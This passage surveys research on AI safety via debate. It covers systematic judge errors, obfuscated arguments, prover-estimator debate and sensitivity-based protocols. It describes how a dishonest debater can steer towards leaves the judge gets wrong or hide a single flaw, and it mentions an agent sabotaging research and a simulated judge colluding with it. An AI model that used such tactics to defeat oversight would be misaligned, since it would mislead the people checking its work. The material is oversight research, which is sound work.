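Having the judge rule on only one leaf does not necessarily protect debate from this build-up, because the debaters choose the leaf. Suppose a judge would give the wrong verdict on 1% of 1,024 leaves, or about ten. If debates ended at random leaves, the judge would be right 99% of the time. But a dishonest debater who knows where the ten are can steer towards one of them, and the judge may then be wrong every time.

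The prime debate has only a hundred leaves, but a judge who is wrong about just one of them can pick the wrong winner. Suppose the judge thinks 91 is prime, although it is 7 times 13. Alice can claim that there are 26 primes up to 100, counting 91 as the extra one. Bob correctly follows the false counts down to 91, but the judge rules for Alice. Or suppose the judge thinks no even number is prime. A dishonest Bob can then beat an honest Alice by leading the debate to 2, the only even prime.

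If the rules allow another level, an honest Bob can answer the first trick by pointing out that 7 times 13 is 91. This wouldn't help on a question where the judge would also reject the correction.

A debater can target only systematic judge errors, which are mistakes that people predictably make on a certain kind of claim. If the judge erred at random 1% of the time, no leaf would be a better target than any other, and a majority vote of three independent judges would reduce the error rate to about 0.03%. Voting does not correct an error that all three judges share, such as believing that 91 is prime.

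Depth makes the problem worse, because each further level doubles the number of leaves. A tree with ten levels has 1,024 leaves, so the judge's error rate has to be below about 0.1% for the expected number of bad leaves to be less than one. With twenty levels, it has to be below about one in a million.

The debaters can exploit such errors without knowing any psychology, because training reinforces whatever wins. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* similarly argues that when AI systems do research, training pressure leaves mainly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Earlier successes may also have relied on an advantage in knowledge that people are losing. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed work that had seemed to show simple oversight protocols succeeding, and conclude in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) that the human evaluators probably did well partly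 because they knew things the models didn't.

### How a safety case deals with the judge

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch a hypothetical safety case for an AI agent that does research for an AI company inside an offline data centre. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. The main danger Buhl and colleagues consider is that the agent will sabotage the research.

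The developers would have to defend four claims: that training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, that an agent playing well mostly answers correctly, that this remains true during use because the training continues, and that the remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.

Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an impractical procedure that explores every argument and counterargument and asks a human judge about every path. The developers have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, and that the procedure's answers are mostly true. The human judge matters most to the second claim. In an online comment, Irving, one of Buhl's co-authors, divides the problem in the same way. He notes that if people are systematically biased, the full procedure can fail however well debate imitates it. His example is that many organisations plan to use AI for safety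 research, and people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

In the sketch, an AI model simulates the human judge, so errors in both people's judgements and the simulation of them need to be limited. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training. To look for systematic errors, they would run trial debates, compare people's verdicts with known answers in subjects such as mathematics, and check for known biases in other subjects. They admit that success in mathematics may not carry over to other subjects, that people may have biases nobody has noticed, and that it is hard to say what error rate would be low enough.

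The simulated judge might also misrepresent people deliberately, perhaps in collusion with the agent. Buhl and colleagues hope to show that the judge isn't capable of this, since it doesn't have to be superhuman. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure.

The fourth claim is needed because some errors will remain. Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent would use each of them to do as much harm as possible. If it takes 1,000 actions in a run and at most 1% are bad, it can take about ten bad actions. The developers are safe if sabotage would require many more than ten and the agent can't continue it from one run to the next. They would also hold several debates about the finished paper and use it only if it passed them all. This would catch a false claim that judges usually reject, but not one that they accept every time. Buhl and colleagues say that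 the whole argument is not that strong with current techniques, and that it doesn't apply where a few mistakes could be catastrophic.

### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

The sketch briefly suggests letting debaters block claims on which people are likely to be wrong. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, turns this idea into a rule. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, $\varepsilon$, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may mark at most that fraction of questions, and whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the human's answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive errors on any such fraction of questions.

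If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, Bob can mark one number in the prime debate. He can mark 91, so that Alice no longer benefits from the judge's mistake, but he can also mark 73 and defeat an honest Alice, because her total depends on every number. The rule therefore protects the judge from false claims but also rejects some true ones, especially those that depend on every leaf being right. To be safe from Bob, Alice needs several separate lines of support, so that her claim still holds if she loses a few answers.

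Wei Dai raised a more extreme version of this difficulty. Suppose the debate is about whether a particular computer program will ever stop running, and the human can answer that question for any program. Only a tiny fraction of the answers bear on this program, so Bob could overrule all of them.

The value of $\varepsilon$ also depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters might ask mostly strange questions that fall within that 1%. Developers can watch the debaters to find out which questions they ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer enough of those questions correctly.

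Bob's list of marked questions would be far too long to write down. Irving suggests adapting cross-examination so that a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, decides whether to mark each question as it comes up. The organisers would test Cliff on a sample of questions to make sure he didn't mark too many. The human wouldn't have to follow any of this, but Cliff would have to think through a great deal in advance, which Irving says could be very hard.

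In the discussion of *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose $\varepsilon$ by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers to check people's answers against. Irving replied that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by giving larger teams of experts more time, and can use those answers to estimate how often people are wrong. Otherwise, they could raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it a little. He admitted that this method isn't ideal. It would set $\varepsilon$ according to how much interference the work can tolerate, and people might be wrong more often than that.

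## Dependencies and flaws that no single step shows

Even if a judge assessed every claim correctly, the protocol would still have to combine the verdicts into the right answer to the original question. The fourth premise of the case for one-step judging is that it does. This premise can fail because subclaims depend on each other, or because an argument is so large that even an opponent who knows the conclusion is wrong cannot find the false step.

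### Subclaims that depend on each other

Suppose the weekend plan needs the hospital's database specialist on Saturday to start the copying and on Sunday to test the result. She works exactly one day that weekend, but neither debater knows which. Let A be the claim that she works on Saturday and B the claim that she works on Sunday. Each has a 50% chance of being true. Multiplying these gives a 25% chance that she works both days, but the correct chance is zero.

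The judge's estimates for A and B are right, but multiplying them is a mistake because the two claims aren't independent. The same mistake can make a good plan look risky. If the plan needed her on either day, rather than both, it would be certain to have her, but someone who treated A and B as independent would put the chance at 75%.

Barnes and Christiano describe how this can hurt an honest debater. The dishonest debater argues that A and B together prove the honest answer wrong. The honest debater is confident, for other reasons, that A and B aren't both true, but doesn't know which is false. If the rules only allow a separate probability for each claim, the honest debater has to give each one 50% and can't tell the judge that A and B are unlikely to both be true.

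Barnes and Christiano's repair is to condition each answer on the earlier ones. The honest debater gives A a 50% chance, and then gives B a 0% chance if A is true:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\times P(B \mid A) = 0.5 \times 0 = 0$$

Here $P(B \mid A)$ means the probability of B if A is true. When a debater asks a series of questions, both sides answer each one as if that debater's answers to the earlier ones were correct.

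This gives the right total, but the judge can no longer rule on B alone. The claim about the technician's Friday night needed context from the claims above it. With conditioning, a step also needs context from its siblings, the other subclaims supporting the same claim. One sibling is easy to keep in mind, but if a debater has asked ten questions, the judge has to assess the last answer taking the other nine as given, and needs someone to point out which of the nine matter.

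Once debaters state probabilities, the rules for winning have to change too. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. A judge who rewards the answer closer to the truth would favour the dishonest debater 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore use a scoring rule that penalises overconfidence. With a logarithmic score, for example, the debater who says 99.99% scores about 0.02 points more than the one who says 98% if the claim is true, but about 5.3 points less if it is false. On average, exaggerating lowers the debater's score by about 0.09 points.

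### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Conditioning helps a debater who knows how a few claims are related. Barnes and Christiano ran into a harder problem in their debates about physics puzzles and found no rule that fixed it. The debaters knew more physics than the judges. The first judges, recruited online, gave poor verdicts, partly because they weren't paying attention. The team then accepted only people who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. Such a person could probably follow an argument but not solve the puzzle alone.

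The debaters choose which claim to examine next, because the judge has no good way to choose. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Barnes compares the judge to someone listening to two physicists who each say the other has made a mistake. The judge could only guess whom to question, but the physicists know which mistake is real. The rules therefore let a debater give up a small part of their score to pick the next claim. An honest debater who does this several times eventually reaches a clear error and wins the points back, but a dishonest debater who keeps giving up points to examine correct claims never recovers them.

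This works only if the honest debater knows where the error is. With an obfuscated argument, the honest debater knows there is an error but has to search for it at random.

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for building such arguments. Suppose Alice has to defend the false claim that the hospital can copy its records in one weekend. Bob has seen hundreds of these transfers and is sure that this one will overrun, but he doesn't know why. Alice looks for a subclaim that would probably be true if she were right, has about a 50% chance of being true if she is wrong, and sounds like something an honest debater would say. She chooses "the network can carry the records at full speed". She then claims that the network can do this and that the copying will finish on time if it can.

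Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he has to guess which. The claim about the network is false if the network is too slow, and the claim that a fast network is enough is false if the old server's discs are too slow. Alice defends whichever claim Bob picks in the same way, perhaps with a subclaim about the cables between the buildings. After many rounds, either Alice is defending something true, or she has collected enough false assumptions to support a false claim easily.

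Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either. If the debaters are copies of one model, this helps her, because if she knew, Bob would probably know too and could point it out.

Barnes and Christiano drew up such claim trees for puzzles about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. As far as they can tell, the method works for every physics question they studied. There seems to be no easy way to find the flaw without checking every claim, because the early branches don't show which half contains it. They also saw the tactic in free-form debates, but dishonest debaters there had so many other ways to cause confusion that it is hard to say how much this one helped.

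The evidence for obfuscation is weaker than some later accounts suggest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that it emerged naturally in this work, and they infer that some debates are likely to drift towards it. Barnes was more cautious, telling Filan that the team hadn't robustly shown the effect by experiment. They had written a number of these arguments, looked them over, and concluded that a debater could become good at producing them with practice. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Humans may also be worse at obfuscation than AI models would be.

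### One false leaf in a thousand

Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic, where anyone can check that the recipe works. F is the false claim that Alice has to defend, and A, B and C are three unrelated claims, each with a 50% chance of being true. "A ⇒ F" means "if A, then F", and it is false only when A is true and F is false.

Alice claims A, and she claims A ⇒ F. If both were true, F would be true as well. She supports each of them with two further claims:

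- For A, she claims B ⇒ A, and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A.
- For A ⇒ F, she claims C ⇒ (A ⇒ F), and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F).

Exactly one of these four leaves is false, but which one depends on facts that neither debater knows.

| The facts | The only false leaf | Why it is false |
|---|---|---|
| A true, C true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | C is true, but A ⇒ F is false |
| A true, C false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | The first part is true because C is false, but A ⇒ F is false |
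| A false, B true | B ⇒ A | B is true, but A is false |
| A false, B false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | The first part is true because B is false, but A is false |

Each row has a 25% chance, so someone who checks one leaf at random will find nothing wrong three times out of four. Only one leaf is false, however many levels Alice adds. At depth 10, someone who checks 50 of the 1,024 leaves at random will find it about 5% of the time, and would need 512 checks for an even chance.

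Bob can reach the false leaf by making ten correct choices in a row. In the prime debate, he chose correctly each time because he knew the true count for each half. Here, the right choice at the top depends on whether A is true, the next depends on B or C, and so on. Bob can't work these out, so he has to guess, and gets all ten right in about one of every 1,024 debates.

Conditioning lets Bob state his position exactly, but it doesn't help him win. He can say that any one leaf is very probably true, but that if the other 1,023 are true, this one must be false. He is right, but when the judge examines the leaf, it will almost certainly be true, because the false one is somewhere else, and Bob will seem mistaken.

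A single false leaf does this much damage because the aggregation rule in Alice's argument is "all must be true". Other rules can be just as fragile. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that counts as true if most papers on a subject support it. If 50 of 99 papers do, one hidden mistake is enough to reverse the result.

### What judges face at the leaves

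A judge who distrusts every long argument that would collapse if one step failed may reject honest arguments, because they can have the same form. Barnes and Christiano drew up two partial claim trees for honest answers to their physics puzzles, and each had around 30 claims when it was less than half finished. An expert may reach an answer quickly by using concepts that a layperson lacks or an instinct for which approach will work. To convince the judge, the expert has to justify those shortcuts or do without them, and either can take many steps.

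The disagreements at the bottom of these trees were tiny. In the largest, one side put the probability of a claim at about 100% and the other put it at 96%. But if an argument needs 30 independent claims, each with a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 29%. A dishonest debater can therefore attack a correct conclusion without calling any of the claims behind it unlikely.

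The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater at a leaf. For example, under a logarithmic score, if the honest debater says 99.9% and the dishonest one says 96%, the score favours the honest debater only if the judge is about 99% sure of the claim. Barnes and Christiano think this is probably too much to ask, since the judge would have to tell 96% confidence from 99% confidence on a point of physics they had just encountered.

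With an obfuscated argument, the judge can be right about 1,023 of 1,024 leaves and still accept a false conclusion because the debate never reached the one false leaf. The judge might recognise that leaf as false at once, but nobody knows which leaf to show them. Better judges therefore wouldn't solve the problem, and neither would more judges unless there were enough to check most of the tree. Systematic judge error is a different problem, in which a dishonest debater steers towards a claim that people predictably get wrong.

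### The factoring example

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, an enormous number that is the product of two primes. Finding the primes is extremely hard, but showing that they exist is much easier. The honest debater says that RSA-2048 has prime factors, citing a test that can identify such numbers without factoring them. To prove that the test is reliable, the debater claims that a lemma (a preliminary result) is true and that it implies the test always works.

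The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 has no prime factors. To support this, the debater picks a number X and claims that no prime factor lies below X and none lies above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which. Anyone who could reliably tell which claim is false could factor the number by repeatedly narrowing the range.

The dishonest debater can copy this complaint, saying that the proof about the test also contains a mistake that is too hard to find. The two cases then look almost the same to the judge, because every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

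*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), an online post, describes a version with many claims instead of two. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that each interval contains no prime factor. At most two of these claims are false, and the opponent can do no better than check the intervals one by one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in a real debate. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that finding a mistake in the proof about the test is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. If nobody can point to a mistake in the proof, there probably isn't one, but failing to find a factor is very little evidence that none exists. They worry more about arguments that differ less obviously, and they note that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

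### Whether anyone would have found the flaw

To tell an honest argument from an obfuscated one, the judge has to decide whether the debaters would have found a flaw if there had been one. The answer depends on the size of the whole tree, how widely the error could be spread, and how well the debaters understand the subject, so no single leaf contains it. When Bob says that there is a flaw but he can't find it, he may be honest and facing an obfuscated argument, or dishonest and facing a sound one. Because the judge saw only one step, interpreting Bob's statement requires nested evaluation again, since the judge has to consider what Bob could have seen in Alice's argument if she had been lying.

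The designer of a protocol can't do this reasoning once for every judge, because the same debaters' ability to find flaws varies between arguments, even on the same subject. Bob might quickly find a mistake in a proof about RSA-2048 but never find the number's factors. The designer would therefore need to recognise in advance which arguments are ones where an unchallenged claim deserves trust, and Barnes and Christiano see no obvious way to do that.

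Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may be trustworthy only when someone could find a flaw by searching at random. This is possible if the argument is small, or if it is robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many flaws. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. A designer could reject all other arguments, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues do in a protocol built to withstand obfuscation, but would then lose some true conclusions. Buhl and colleagues say that debate needs a solution to obfuscated arguments, among other things, before it can support their safety case.

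A reader of Barnes and Christiano's report suggested making both debaters write out their complete arguments before the debate starts. The honest debater could then quote any passage that lacked support or contradicted another. Barnes agreed that this would work and said it was close to how she imagined debates would run in practice. But the suggestion works only for arguments short enough to write out in full, and debate was meant to handle much longer ones.

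### Debating whether an argument is obfuscated

Another reader thought the honest debater should respond to an obfuscated argument by starting a debate about whether it is obfuscated. Barnes called this the obvious next step. The new debate would turn a judgement about the whole tree into one more claim, which the debaters could break down like any other. This would probably succeed in the RSA-2048 example, because the judge can easily confirm that factoring large numbers is hard.

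In other cases, an expert may find an argument suspicious without being able to explain why. Barnes told Filan that an argument about mechanics might look fishy to her because arguments about energy are generally simpler. If the judge asked how she knew, she could say only that she had tried both approaches on many problems and energy had worked better. A dishonest debater could claim the same about forces. Barnes said she would have no idea what a reasonable argument in quantum physics looks like, and a judge who knows little mechanics is in a similar position when she talks about energy.

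The debaters could settle the matter by going through past problems if they remembered how well the energy approach had worked on each one. One debater would state how well it had worked on each half of the problems, and the other would challenge whichever figure was wrong. The dispute would then narrow as it does in the prime debate. But an AI model's past problems are its training data, and Barnes thinks it unreasonable to expect a model to remember how well a rule of thumb did on each example, even if it learned the rule from those examples.

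For this kind of knowledge, Christiano had suggested a technique that he and Barnes call imitative generalization. It searches for a set of written rules that people consider plausible in advance and that give the right results when people apply them to the training data. A judge could then consult the rules about energy and forces without re-examining thousands of problems. Barnes told Filan that nobody yet had a version that seemed likely to work.

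A debate about obfuscation can also become obfuscated. Alice may use a long claim tree to argue that Bob would have found any flaw, and Bob may again be sure that it contains a mistake without knowing where. She can also accuse Bob's honest argument of being obfuscated, leaving the judge with two such disputes. The proposal is still useful because it handles cases where the reasons for suspicion are short and easy to check, but in other cases the judge faces the same problem again in the debate about obfuscation.

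*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way to test the debaters' abilities instead of arguing about them. Suppose Alice has claimed that a large number has no prime factor in any of a long list of intervals. Bob multiplies two primes that he chose and asks a copy of Alice, who hasn't seen the debate, the same kind of question about the product. If she answers wrongly, Bob can prove it because he knows the factors. If she admits she doesn't know, she probably didn't know for the original number either. The judge could follow this test without thinking about the rest of the argument.

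However, Bob needs test problems that he can solve himself and that Alice can't distinguish from the real ones. The post describes a cryptography problem for which it is hard to create even one solved example. Also, Alice's failure on a test problem is evidence only if the original problem was about equally difficult, and nobody has found a useful way to state that condition precisely.

A commenter on the post suggested that obfuscation may be possible only in certain circumstances. A dishonest debater has to spread the error over many leaves. This is easy with prime factors, but it may often be hard, and people may be able to tell when it is hard. Someone who lied about how to translate a text, for example, might soon contradict themselves. If people could identify the safe subjects in advance, a designer could again do the reasoning on the judge's behalf. The reply was that mild forms of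 the problem are common. When the task is to find the best of something, Alice may offer her best answer so far while knowing that more work would turn up a better one. Bob can usually expose this if he is allowed to spend more effort than she did.

### The same problem without an opponent

Amplification, where an overseer splits a question among assistants, has a version of this problem, which Barnes describes as a decomposition that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. For example, an overseer who wants to know whether RSA-2048 has prime factors might ask one assistant whether there are any below X and another whether there are any above X. Neither assistant can find one, so both say no. The overseer combines the two answers correctly but reaches a false conclusion. If the overseer had asked about a primality test instead, the assistants could have given the right answer.

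Barnes worries that people can't always tell a bad decomposition from a good one without working through the whole tree of subquestions. An unlucky choice of subquestions can cause this problem even when everyone is honest.

Recursive reward modeling can fail in a similar way. An assistant checking a large program for bugs would report none whether the program had no bugs or had one the assistant couldn't find. To know how much to trust the report, the human has to judge whether the assistant would have found a bug in this program if there were one. The assistant's record on earlier programs is good evidence only if their bugs were about as hard to find, and that record leaves out any bugs that everyone missed.

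## What depth costs when the judge sees one step

In theory, a judge can settle a very deep debate while reading almost none of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits a judge has to inspect to reach the right verdict, and the count is about 20 when the question comes with a million bits of material. But theorems published since 2023 show that others must do the work the judge avoids. The debaters may have to write out and check an enormous argument, or people may have to run the debate thousands of times. The newer protocols also reject arguments that would fail if a few subclaims were wrong, even when those arguments are correct.

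### Reading twenty bits

The saving comes from cross-examination. Alice writes down every intermediate result of the calculation by which the judge would have decided the debate. Bob points to one result that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. If the calculation has $m$ steps, each combining two earlier results, the judge has to read at most

$$\log_2 m + 3$$

bits. With a million steps, the first term comes to about 20, and those 20 bits are just the number of the step Bob has chosen. The other three are the two results that went into the step and the result Alice wrote down.

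Irving and colleagues' 2018 theorem limited the judge's running time but not how much of the debate the judge had to follow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues close much of this gap by proving that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length can decide everything an efficient judge could decide by reading the full transcript. This is close to the minimum, because if the answer depends on every bit of an $n$-bit question, the judge must read at least $\log_2 n$ bits, and choosing at random which bits to read saves at most about three bits.

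This is good support for the premise that the human faces one claim at a time, but weaker support for the premise that the human can judge that claim without knowing the rest. An algorithm with a complete diagram of the calculation can look up what step 614,203 is for, while a person would have to ask. The theorem also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. It is still an open question whether the judge can read so little when the debaters have ordinary limits, or when the judge has to consult human values.

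### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, drop the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. Their debates are doubly efficient because an honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem takes, and the judge needs far less. They treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers single questions. The debaters can predict its answers from what they have learned about people.

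Their example is an AI system that drafts legal contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, so the system needs feedback on every passage, but no expert has time to read every draft. In the cross-examination version, Alice writes out her whole argument that the contract is sound, Bob points to one alleged mistake, and a person judges that passage. If people's answers are consistent, the number of human judgements is the same for ten pages as for ten thousand. An honest debater can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. An obfuscated argument gives Alice no advantage, because she has to write out every step and Bob can check them all.

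For the judge to check only one step, Alice has to write out every step. A claim tree with five levels and 99 subclaims under each claim has about 9.5 billion leaves, and her argument would have to cover all of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a key limitation. Their theorems apply only to arguments that people could have checked in full, given enough time.

People also disagree with each other, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves one out because she predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

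The number of human answers now grows with $K^2$, where $K$ measures how sensitive the final answer is to changes in people's answers. If people's probability of saying yes shifts by one percentage point on every question, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most about $K$ points. The method reduces the number of human answers only if $K$ is much smaller than the square root of the argument's length. Even when $K$ is 1 and the number of answers is constant, the published protocol calls for millions of human answers to the disputed question, though a tighter proof would probably need fewer.

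### Putting probabilities on the subclaims

Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion but gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true, without having to find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim for the next round where she thinks Bob's probability is too high or too low. At the bottom of the recursion, a human answers one yes-or-no question, and a formula compares the answer with Bob's probability.

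In the factoring example, suppose Alice divides the possible factors into ten intervals and falsely claims that none contains a factor. Bob doesn't know which one does, so he gives each a 10% chance. The interval Alice chooses probably contains no factor, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she divides that interval into ten more, he is off by about one point. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so it is very small. When neither debater can find the flaw, Alice now loses, whereas Bob lost in the older game.

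Alice can also earn rewards before the last round by showing that Bob's probabilities are inconsistent. For example, if Bob says a true claim is probably false but then gives high probabilities to all the subclaims that support it, an honest Alice can earn a reward based on the difference. The available reward grows each round, so even if Bob lies for several rounds, Alice gains more than she has lost when he finally tells the truth or the human contradicts him.

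Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward low using little more computation than she does. His computation stays that low only if each claim has few subclaims, because he has to represent a probability for every pattern of true and false answers. Ten subclaims have 1,024 patterns, and 99 have about $6 \times 10^{29}$. The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers. Nobody could run that procedure without knowing those answers, so in practice training would have to find him.

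The guarantee against dishonesty holds even if Alice's argument is obfuscated. But an honest Alice needs an argument in which small errors in Bob's probabilities for the subclaims don't add up to a large error about the claim. Otherwise, Bob can defeat a correct argument by slightly doubting each of its many steps. This requirement makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, since a false claim still fails.

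Barnes was impressed by the technical work. But in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving's post announcing the protocol, she wrote that it shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem for recursive methods.

### How easily a few errors reverse a claim

The letter ρ (rho) stands for sensitivity, a number measuring how easily a few hidden errors in the subclaims can reverse the claim above. Take Li and colleagues' example of a claim that counts as true if most papers support it, and suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 answers must be wrong. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and has about a one in four chance of finding an error. ρ is therefore about 4. (It is exactly 4 if one ignores rounding and treats the papers as proportions.)

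If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, Bob may have to check all 50 to find the one error that matters, and ρ is 50. If the rule is "all must be true", one error is enough, and ρ always equals the number of subclaims, which here is 99.

The general definition also covers rules that give some subclaims more weight than others. Call a set of subclaims a reversing set if changing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the claim. Then

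$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{where } t_i \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \text{ for every reversing set } B.$$

Here $t_i$ is the amount of attention Bob gives to subclaim $i$. The amounts within each reversing set must add up to at least 1, and ρ is the smallest total across all subclaims that satisfies this. In the example with 66 papers, each paper receives 1/17, so the total is about 3.9. If Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to $t_i$, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one from any given reversing set. ρ is called the fractional block sensitivity.

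### The July 2026 correction

The same number measures how much damage a dishonest Bob can do in prover-estimator debate. Suppose all 99 papers support the claim, and Bob can misstate each paper's probability by one percentage point without Alice gaining much. If the claim requires all 99 papers to be right, he can say there is a 99% chance that exactly one is wrong but that he has no idea which. By his estimates, each paper is still 99% likely to be right, but the claim is only 1% likely to be true. Under majority rule, the most he can do is say there is about a 2% chance that a random group of 50 papers are all wrong. A one-point error in each paper's probability therefore becomes a 99-point error in the claim's probability when all the papers must be right, and an error of about two points under majority rule.

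The July 2026 version of the prover-estimator paper corrects the definition of stability, the condition that keeps this damage small. The earlier definition required Bob's conditional probability for each paper to be close to the truth, whatever he had assumed about the papers before it. Even after ten papers had turned out to be wrong, he would still have to give the eleventh about a 99% chance of being right. Errors in the papers would then be nearly independent, and the chance of 50 papers failing together would be practically zero.

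The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, meaning each paper's overall chance of being correct. Bob can now claim that the papers are either all correct or all wrong, perhaps because they share a dataset. Alice can't easily refute this by challenging one paper, since Bob's probability for each paper is only slightly off.

The main theorem in the earlier version required a stability value of one half, so Bob's errors would have halved at each level on the way up a deep argument. Under the corrected definition, the value is at least 1 for any claim that can be reversed, because Bob can always put a small probability on a whole reversing set, so errors at best stay the same size. The earlier version also suggested stabilizing delicate arguments by taking votes among many independent pieces of evidence. Independence now protects Alice less, because Bob doesn't have to treat the evidence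 as independent in his estimates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that the corrected condition is the same as a limit on fractional block sensitivity. An honest Alice can count on an average reward of at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}},$$

where $d$ is the protocol depth. If ρ is 4 and $d$ is 5, this comes to 1/4,096, on a scale where the last round alone can be worth up to 1. Training would have to pick up that signal.

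Stability isn't enough, because Alice must also be able to answer her own subclaims correctly. Irving explained in an online discussion that without this condition, one could rewrite a problem in a redundant mathematical form that always provides plenty of independent evidence. The problem would look stable, but Alice might be unable to answer any of the new questions.

### Choosing a path at random

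In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that uses ρ directly. Before the debate, everyone agrees on an aggregation rule and a limit for ρ. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates ρ from the rule and her answers. If ρ is over the limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using the weights from the definition, and Alice has to split it the same way. After $d$ levels, a human judges one leaf, and Alice wins if the human agrees with her answer.

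Suppose Alice's original claim is false. If all her answers about the subclaims were correct, the rule would have given the correct answer about the claim, so some of them must be wrong. Correcting the wrong ones would reverse the claim, which means that they form a reversing set. Bob therefore has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a subclaim about which Alice is wrong. If he does, the next round starts from another false answer, and the same reasoning applies. The chance that the debate reaches a false leaf, or that Alice has already lost, is at least

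$$\underbrace{\frac1\rho\times\frac1\rho\times\cdots\times\frac1\rho}_{d\text{ levels}}=\frac{1}{\rho^d}.$$

If ρ is 4 and the depth is 5, that is at least 1 in 1,024. The full tree has 99 subclaims under each claim and about 9.5 billion leaves.

| What Alice claims at each level | ρ | ρ^d for depth 1 | ρ^d for depth 3 | ρ^d for depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of the subclaims are true, and most must be | 4 | 4 | 64 | 1,024 |
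| 50 of 99 are true, and most must be | 50 | 50 | 125,000 | 312,500,000 |
| All 99 are true, and all must be | 99 | 99 | 970,299 | 9,509,900,499 |

A single debate will probably miss the lie, so people have to repeat the debate. If each debate has a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching Alice, it takes about 4,700 debates to have a 99% chance of catching her at least once. If a person needs a minute to judge each leaf, judging one answer takes about two working weeks, though the person never has to think about more than one leaf at a time. With ten levels instead of five, $\rho^d$ would be over a million.

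Bob's task is much easier than in the prime debate, where he had to know the true counts to choose the right half. Here he only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims. The guarantee is also stronger than in prover-estimator debate. It holds for each question, not just on average, and honesty is the best strategy for either debater whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training Bob several times for every change to Alice.

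### Why the cost cannot fall much further

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgement can only answer questions and the leaves are all different. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker who sees the whole claim tree, asks about any leaves in any order, and may talk to Alice. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then for any method of checking, there is a set of leaves that the checker will probably miss but that would reverse the conclusion. A checker who wants to be right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ must therefore ask at least

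$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d$$

questions. For 99% reliability with ρ at 4 and five levels, this means at least 1,004.

This lower bound is compatible with doubly-efficient debate, where a person may need to judge only one step, because it counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's. Bob predicts how a human would judge each step, and he may have to work through all 9.5 billion leaves before he knows which one to show the judge. AI systems can take over most of the judging if they predict people accurately, but people and AI systems together still have to make about $\rho^d$ judgements.

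The leaves have to be different questions because one answer would settle a thousand copies of the same question. The other condition, that human judgement can be used only by asking people questions, is harder to avoid. Some classical proof systems need far less checking, but they use the code of the calculation, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement in the same way. They leave open whether weaker access would help, or whether Bob could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power.

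### What the theorems assume about people

In every protocol that uses an oracle, the human answers single questions without needing context. In the October 2026 protocol, the correct answer at a leaf is whatever the human says, so a systematic error by the judge counts as correct, and the theorem does not protect against it.

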